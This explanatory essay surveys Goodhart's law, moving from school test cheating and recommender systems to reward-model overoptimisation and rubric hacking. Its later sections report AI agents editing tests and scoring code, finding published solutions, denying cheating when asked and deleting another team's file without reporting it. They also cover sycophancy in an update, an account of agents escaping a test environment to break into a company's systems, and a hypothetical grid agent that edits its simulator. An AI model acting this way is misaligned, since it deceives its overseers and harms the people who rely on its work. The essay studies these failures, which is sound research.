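Suspicious answer patterns and jumps in scores can each appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often they appeared together. The two were only weakly related among classes with ordinary answer patterns, but jumps in scores suddenly became much more common among classes with the most suspicious answers. They attributed the excess to cheating by teachers or administrators, and estimated that such cheating occurred in 4–5% of classrooms each year.

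The true rate of cheating is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered three answers for a quarter of the pupils in a class, their method detected the change only 4% of the time. It also rarely flagged honest teachers, with a false alarm in 2% of cases when they simulated a teacher who raised the scores of half the class by six questions.

In spring 2002 the school system let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating by staff. The table shows how much scores had risen since the previous year, according to each test.

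| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average official gain across the city was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics. In the classrooms most likely to have cheated, most of the unusually large reading gain disappeared on the retest. The remaining gain was about average, so these pupils had apparently learned about as much as anyone else, even though cheating had inflated their official scores. In the second group, cheating had hidden unusually poor progress. The third group kept nearly all of its gains, so the retest also cleared teachers whom a crude check on score jumps would have flagged.

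Cheating in Chicago classrooms increased when low test scores began to carry penalties. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterwards it began holding back pupils who failed to meet minimum scores. About 1.1% of classrooms cheated on any given test by Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition. In classrooms with low previous scores, one policy raised this rate by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65. There was no significant change in high-scoring classrooms, where neither policy posed much of a threat. Cheating was also about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

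None of this shows that the policies did more harm than good. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that such policies raise achievement, and they think ordinary exam security could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

### Recommenders that change what people click on

A website that recommends content to maximise clicks also influences what its users will want to click on later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that developers often test recommendation algorithms on a fixed set of past data, which cannot include the effects of releasing them. They designed a simulation around this kind of feedback, and in it, choosing a recommender by an apparently good measure led to a terrible one.

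Each item in the simulation is just a number, and the user has a built-in taste of 0.2. The user's current taste is a mixture of that and everything the recommender has shown so far:

current taste = (α × 0.2 + sum of items seen) / (α + number of items seen).

A user with a larger α resists influence better. After ten items that average 0.5, a user with an α of 50 has a current taste of 0.25, while one with an α of 5 has reached 0.4. After each item, the user says whether the next should be higher or lower, and the recommender moves in that direction, in steps that shrink over time. The developers choose only the step sizes, and they assume that α is 50 when it is 5.

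A step size of 0.19 looked best under the developers' assumption, but 0.31 was best for the real user. This seemingly small difference was enough to make the real user's satisfaction collapse. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's figures, a step size of 0.31 would have scored only about 7% below the top on the developers' measure.

The collapse owes a lot to how the simulation scores satisfaction. Each of the 100 rounds adds

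1 / (0.00001 + gap²),

where the gap is the distance between the item and the user's current taste. An exact match in a single round is worth 100,000, more than the best total anyone achieved over all 100 rounds, while missing by 0.1 is worth about 100. A recommender's total can therefore depend on whether one or two items land almost exactly on the user's taste, and a small mistake about that taste can ruin it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say the example is not compelling evidence about practice. It also gives full credit for satisfying tastes that the recommender has shifted, so it does not count the shift itself as a harm.

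*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studies a real recommender. Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

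The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Users still wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political content, maximising engagement therefore gave users less of what they said they wanted than no ranking at all.

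Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the resulting timeline had less anger and hostility. But hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The experiment gives a limited idea of what a platform could achieve by ranking this way, because it used only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement.

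The audit covered a single point in time, so it did not test whether the algorithm changes what people want. If it does, the comparison may understate its influence. The algorithm could also have shaped the tweets in the unranked timeline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and writers learn which posts it promotes. Other studies have not found lasting changes in users' beliefs due to ranking algorithms.

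### A conjecture about more capable agents

Wang and Huang conjecture that an AI agent will game a fixed evaluation while it is weak (the Goodhart regime) and begin to degrade the evaluation once it is capable enough (the Campbell regime). They use "degrade" to mean producing work that is harder to assess, such as reasoning so long and intricate that the evaluator misses its flaws, rather than editing the evaluator's code.

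The argument rests on diminishing returns. Suppose an agent that spends e units of effort on good work earns a score of √e, and each unit it spends on making its work hard to check earns 0.1. At first, good work adds much more to the score. After 25 units, another unit of good work adds less than 0.1, so the agent spends any remaining effort on making its work hard to check. An agent with a budget of 20 units would do only good work, while an agent with the same goal and a budget of 100 would spend 25 on good work and 75 on making it hard to check.

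In this example, the developers gain nothing from making the agent more capable once its budget passes 25. Wang and Huang also conjecture that there may be a *capability trap*, a range in which a more capable agent produces a worse outcome than a less capable one.

The paper acknowledges that it proves neither conjecture. Its argument assumes that an evaluation never covers more as the agent improves. The paper calls this assumption plausible but not undeniable, and it might fail if the developers improved the evaluator at the same time. The paper also does not show in general that the advantage of degrading the evaluation keeps growing once it appears.

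Another gap is that an agent in Wang and Huang's main model has no reason to degrade its evaluation, because it loses credit when the evaluation covers fewer dimensions of quality. For example, if there are two equally valuable dimensions and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to what it learned in training, its own objective reaches 1.12 when the evaluation covers one dimension but only 0.71 when it covers neither. The conjecture requires an evaluator that gives credit for what it cannot assess, as a tired examiner might pass a proof that is too long to follow. Some evaluators surely do this, but the main model does not include it.

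### Matching the repair to the failure

Suppose a district's reading scores have risen sharply, but secondary schools find that their new pupils read no better than earlier intakes did. The district could start as Jacob and Levitt did, by repeating the same kind of test a few weeks later, run by outside staff. If the gains vanish, someone tampered with the results, and the district needs to secure its exam papers. Better questions would not help, because staff could alter the answers to those too.

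If the gains hold up, the district could give a reading test in a format the schools have never seen. Gains that appear only on the familiar test suggest that teachers have adapted to its questions. The district could then vary the questions each year or keep part of the test secret, but it should expect to keep making such changes, because teachers will go on adapting.

Pupils might also do well on both tests and still be unable to read a whole book. Both tests then probably measure a skill, such as finding facts in short passages, that does little to make them good readers. Exam security and secret questions would not fix this. The district would have to try different kinds of teaching in randomly chosen schools and see which improve reading later.

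The problem may instead be limited to the schools with the highest scores, where teachers have pushed a useful practice far beyond the range anyone has studied. In that case, the district could keep the test but stop rewarding gains above the level where higher scores still accompany better reading.

Several of these failures often occur together, and fixing them may not require dropping the measure. The four-hour target led English hospitals to admit patients who received little further treatment, and the government paid for those admissions. Cutting the payment for such stays might have reduced the waste, while abolishing the target would probably have brought back the longer waits and the deaths associated with them.

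## What happens when language models are trained harder against a proxy

AI researchers can come close to repeating the same situation under a weak incentive and a strong one, which a school district can't do with a school year. They train a language model against a judge that is cheap to run, save copies along the way, and have a better judge mark each copy's answers. The first judge's score is the proxy and the better judge's is the gold reward. Comparing the two shows whether overoptimisation sets in, and after how much training.

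### The 2022 curves

The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the gold judge, because paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. The gold judge chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning.

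Under both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it peak sooner. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at a d of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. It returns to its starting value at a d of 5, which would take about 200 billion answers, so in this example nobody could push the gold reward below its starting value by selection alone. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced.

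Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models gave a smaller β and a higher peak. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

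Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy wouldn't explain the fall in gold reward, because the gold reward would then rise whenever the proxy did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which training produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

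The formula for reinforcement learning also implies a benefit from fresh feedback. If the developers cover the same total distance in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold reward should be higher by β × d × log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not check.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation still occurs with these methods and follows the same formula, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

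### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose developers have M comparisons and let the model move up to a KL divergence of K from its starting point. The largest possible gain in gold reward then grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

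In the proof, the value of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. Moving the model by K is roughly like picking the best of e^K answers, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the gain can't exceed √(2K) standard deviations. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than choosing the best of those 2M.

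The formula implies that developers should increase K in line with log M. Setting K lower wastes some of their data, and setting it higher risks overoptimisation without any gain. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds only 2.3 to the useful budget. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the budget and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Doubling the gain from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

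This is less restrictive than it sounds for best-of-N, because adding 2.3 to K means comparing ten times as many answers. Developers with ten times the data can therefore search ten times as widely, but the benefit of doing so grows slowly.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and found the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. The square root of log M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks, and for about 95–96% when they added noise that reversed a third of the comparisons.

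The results are strong evidence that the gain grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0% against 99.2%, though the square root did better for the larger proxies. Each question contributed 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also covered more questions, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing more kinds of question.

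The fits concern only the height of the peaks, so the rule for setting K comes from the theory. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. Their theory predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues saw a fall. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each answer's value given the data, and maximising such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models are worse estimates, so maximising them can lower it.

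### Judges that tick off criteria

For many questions, such as a request for medical advice, no program can check whether an answer is right. Developers now often write a *rubric* for each question, a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

A rubric's criteria can be odd, even though a rubric looks more transparent than a reward model's single number. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children tend to get a particular elbow injury. The rubric gives credit for the correct ages, but also for using each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice and for including the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

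Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded them. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and a gold judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the test answers. The gold judge cost 20 times as much, so developers don't use judges like it for every answer in training.

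The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the training judge's score had reached 72%, while the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a separate run on science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Both declines are measured from the peak, so they show that training went on too long, but they do not show that the model ended up worse than it started.

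A gold judge that was too strict throughout would lower the whole curve without bending it, so it could not produce this pattern, though a judge that became stricter as the answers changed style could. But the answers themselves also suggest that something had gone wrong. Late in training they were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran up to the length limit. The training judge's mistakes were almost all in the model's favour. At step 600, it passed answers that the gold judge failed on 41.5% of the medical criteria, and did the reverse on only 2.5%.

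### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are still comparable. The selection changes the next time the question comes up, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time.

Suppose a rubric has eight criteria of equal weight. One answer beats the group's average by 0.8 on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.1 on all eight. Both lead by 0.8 in total under the full rubric. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 0.4 on average, but the first answer's lead is either 0.8 or 0, while the second's is usually between 0.3 and 0.5. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that is slightly better on every criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as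 an intuition, not an established explanation.

The table gives gold scores in per cent. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and questions | Peak, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Late, 30% left out | Late, 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
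| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Every late score with dropout is below the same model's peak without it, so stopping at that peak would have worked better. But developers need a gold judge to identify the peak.

The smaller gains may also be due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues did repeat the 4B medical run that left out half the criteria. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, and the second score is no better than the full rubric's. The gains of 6 to 7 points on science at 8B are more convincing, though nobody has repeated those runs.

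Rubrics often contain several nearly identical criteria, and a trick that exploits them still works if any one remains. If each of three near-copies has an even chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria as a block, which raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six comparisons. However, the largest gain came from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs, and in the earlier pair of runs the block method scored 1.1 points lower.

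### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A model can exploit either a judge's mistakes in applying the rubric or what the rubric leaves out. A better judge helps only with the first problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. During training, its answers were scored against rubrics by either GPT-4o mini, as a weak judge, or the larger GPT-OSS-120B, as a strong one. A panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's came from the judging.

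Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in training, about two thirds of the model's apparent new progress on medical questions came from the judge's mistakes. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

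The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, hinted at a point without making it, or were merely on the right topic.

The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As training improves the model, it becomes more likely to write such answers without the rubric, so the difference shrinks. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score gave no such warning because it kept rising almost to the end.

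Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge with those from the model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

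The content of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. Adding another sentence could therefore earn credit and would rarely lose any. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. The result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an optimiser gives up the features that the proxy omits. However, Mahmoud and colleagues have shown only a correlation between the kinds of criteria and the decline.

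This comparison is with the untrained model, so if the judges without the rubric are right, training made the model worse. But its score on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics kept improving until the end of training, whereas the score of the model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. HealthBench may share the training rubrics' blind spot, since about three quarters of its weight also rewards including things. On the other hand, a judge asked for an overall impression may undervalue thoroughness in a medical answer. Whether the training helped or harmed therefore depends on whether HealthBench or the judges' overall impression is taken as the measure of the goal.

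### An update that flattered its users

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with the update. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The account is good evidence that user ratings contributed, but OpenAI did not publish an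 experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the positive results. The trial was a poor substitute for a gold judge because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was how much people liked an answer at the time. A person may like hearing that a bad plan is brilliant and regret the plan only after acting on it.

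### Agents that game their tests

An AI agent that writes and runs code can raise its score in ways that Gao and colleagues' models could not. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that agents had modified the tests or the scoring code, often successfully. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, where they could edit the test files or write a program that just returned the expected answers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated openly. A language model that read the agents' work detected the clear cases well, and hidden tests improved detection only a little.

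Cheating can greatly inflate estimates of what models can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Telling the models not to cheat, listing the forbidden methods and threatening automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. It also shifted some of the cheating from web searches to probing the test system, and four models cheated more under some of these instructions.

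Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Better-designed tests remove many opportunities to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes to the environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without lowering the success rate. But models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate may mean only that the honest solution was easy to find. In 72% of the episodes with cheating, the model stated a rationale for the exploit in its written reasoning, which suggests that models often treat a shortcut as a legitimate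 way to solve the problem.

Agents that work together can pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still did it. The instruction may have made first-round cheating more common than it would be in ordinary work, since it came close to telling agents that only passing the tests mattered, but it can't explain the difference that seeing a cheat made.

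The examples above come from tests, but people also report such behaviour in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how common the problem is.

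### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs each model through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across the scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Some of the rates below come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

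| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top show that capable agents don't have to cheat often. Even within Google DeepMind, one model cheated nearly eight times as often as another.

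Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This case is closer to the problem of omitted features, because the agent sacrificed something that its instructions didn't mention rather than fooling a grader.

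An average across scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is spread. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario should avoid the first agent but might accept the second. The rates work well for comparing models, but they depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so a user can't infer from them how often an agent will cheat on their own work.

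Unlike the earlier experiments, the tracker doesn't vary optimisation pressure, so it can show that a released model cheats, but not whether more training against a proxy made it do so. A low cheating rate is also good publicity, so developers now have a reason to train for it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but developers could still train on similar scenarios. Their agents might then cheat less in those scenarios and just as often elsewhere.

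A model that cheats on a test can also do damage outside the test. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Better judges and larger models

The gold judges in these experiments are proxies too. Gao and colleagues point out that their design can't detect a mismatch between the gold judge's verdicts and what people want. In an experiment they cite, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because human raters rewarded that appearance. If a gold judge has the same weakness as the judge used in training, both scores will rise while the answers get worse. The experiments are therefore better at revealing overoptimisation than at ruling it out.

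Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from different companies, which makes shared weaknesses less likely but doesn't rule them out. They also found that the panel agreed with human experts about as much as human experts usually agree with one another. But that comparison covered individual criteria. The evidence of an actual loss came from the panel's verdicts on overall quality, which are harder to check in this way.

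The curves may also not apply to the largest models, which have far more parameters than any model trained in these experiments. Within the range tested, size made no large difference. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-judge experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of undeserved credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. In Yang and colleagues' science runs without dropout, the average late score was 25% below the peak for the 8B model, 34% for the 4B model and 32% for the 1.7B model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models rely more heavily on simple features such as length. On this evidence, larger models are no more prone to overoptimisation than smaller ones, and may be slightly less so.

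Larger models may also do things that smaller ones can't. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Some agents now rewrite the tests that grade them. A curve fitted to models that could only write answers doesn't predict when a more capable model will start rewriting its tests, or how much its score will then overstate the quality of its work.

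## Whether a fixed objective leads a very capable system to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an AI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to circle endlessly, collecting rewards, instead of finishing the race. This behaviour hurts nobody, and a designer can change the reward.

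In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most reward hacking is harmless and that designers can typically patch a failure once they find it. They still argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, because there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

Their argument concerns objectives that score only outcomes, which they call *consequentialist*. An objective could instead score actions, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. Developers want to score outcomes because they can then reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But this leaves the system free to use methods nobody has thought about.

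In the main example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because it would struggle to write a change that anyone would accept.

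### What the theorem compares

In the formal model, the goal gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer builds a proxy that scores outcomes, without knowing the details of the world where the agent will act. The agent then learns exactly how that world works and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the best average result of a plan chosen without information about the world or the goal. For example, a robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. They also think of the contemporary value as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The *primordial value* is the best average result of expertly maximising an objective unrelated to the goal. They expect it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary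 value, since a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

The *safety threshold* lies between these two values, and an average result below it counts as catastrophic. A catastrophe in this sense is roughly what Neth calls an actual loss. Its size depends on where the threshold is, and it need not involve any deaths.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understood the world could bring it about, averaged over all the worlds the designer considers possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that the average result can reach the safety threshold only if

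bits ≥ KL factor / highest attainability of any outcome,

where "bits" means the amount of information that the proxy carries about the goal. If t is the safety threshold and b is a baseline, the KL factor is

t × log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b)).

The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it is based on. The KL factor is therefore large when pursuing the wrong objective expertly would almost always turn out badly.

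### Why the proxy needs so much information

A simple case from the paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and has value 1, and the rest have value 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million lots, and only one lot will be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which one.

The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable lot. For that choice to be safe half the time, the proxy must usually give its top score to a safe outcome in about half of the lots. This takes at least 4 bits per lot, and information about one lot doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that must list a new safe outcome for each case where the earlier ones are impossible.

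Four million bits is half a megabyte, about the size of a novel stored as plain text. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so conveying 4 million bits would take at least 4 million choices, 13 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest data set. That would be expensive, but a large company could afford it, and written feedback can convey more than one bit. With these numbers, the theorem doesn't show that a safe objective is unattainable.

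Other numbers give very different results. The table keeps the safety threshold at 0.5.

| Baseline | Highest attainability | Information needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in a million | 6 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes |

The baseline matters much less than attainability, because the requirement depends on the baseline logarithmically. Cutting the baseline from a thousandth to 10⁻³⁰ makes the requirement only 12 times larger, while making every outcome a billion times harder to attain makes the requirement a billion times larger.

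For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Both figures are illustrative, and the first is doubtful. An outcome in their example is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which could well fill terabytes. But the KL factor depends on how much information it takes to find *some* safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes about 10 bits, however long each record is. It would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They could be that rare if nearly every detail of the record mattered, but most details need not matter if the utility depends mainly on the power staying on.

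### Whether similar outcomes can share information

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues recognise this as a limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula is unchanged, except that attainability is now the highest probability with which the agent could reach any outcome in a group.

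This can greatly reduce the requirement. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome is attainable in one world in a million, independently of the others. If the result of each plan is certain, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group in 63% of worlds. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the requirement falls from 4 million bits to about 6.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. They assume that, in a given world, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the requirement does not fall. But the outcomes in the example above are also equally attainable on average. The argument depends on similar outcomes becoming impossible together, and the paper gives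 no evidence that they usually do.

If the requirement is 6 bits, the theorem no longer rules out a safe 6-bit proxy, but it doesn't show that a 6-bit proxy would be safe. The second version also takes the groups as given, although working out which outcomes are equally good is a large part of describing a goal. The theorem therefore helps explain how too little information could lead to catastrophe, but it gives little idea of how much information a real system would need.

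### An objective that can change

The designer in the model needs 4 million bits only because the proxy must be ready before anyone knows which lot is attainable. A designer who could wait to find out would need 4 bits. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers should do better by updating the proxy as they watch the agent, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover such systems, and they don't establish when updating would prevent a catastrophe.

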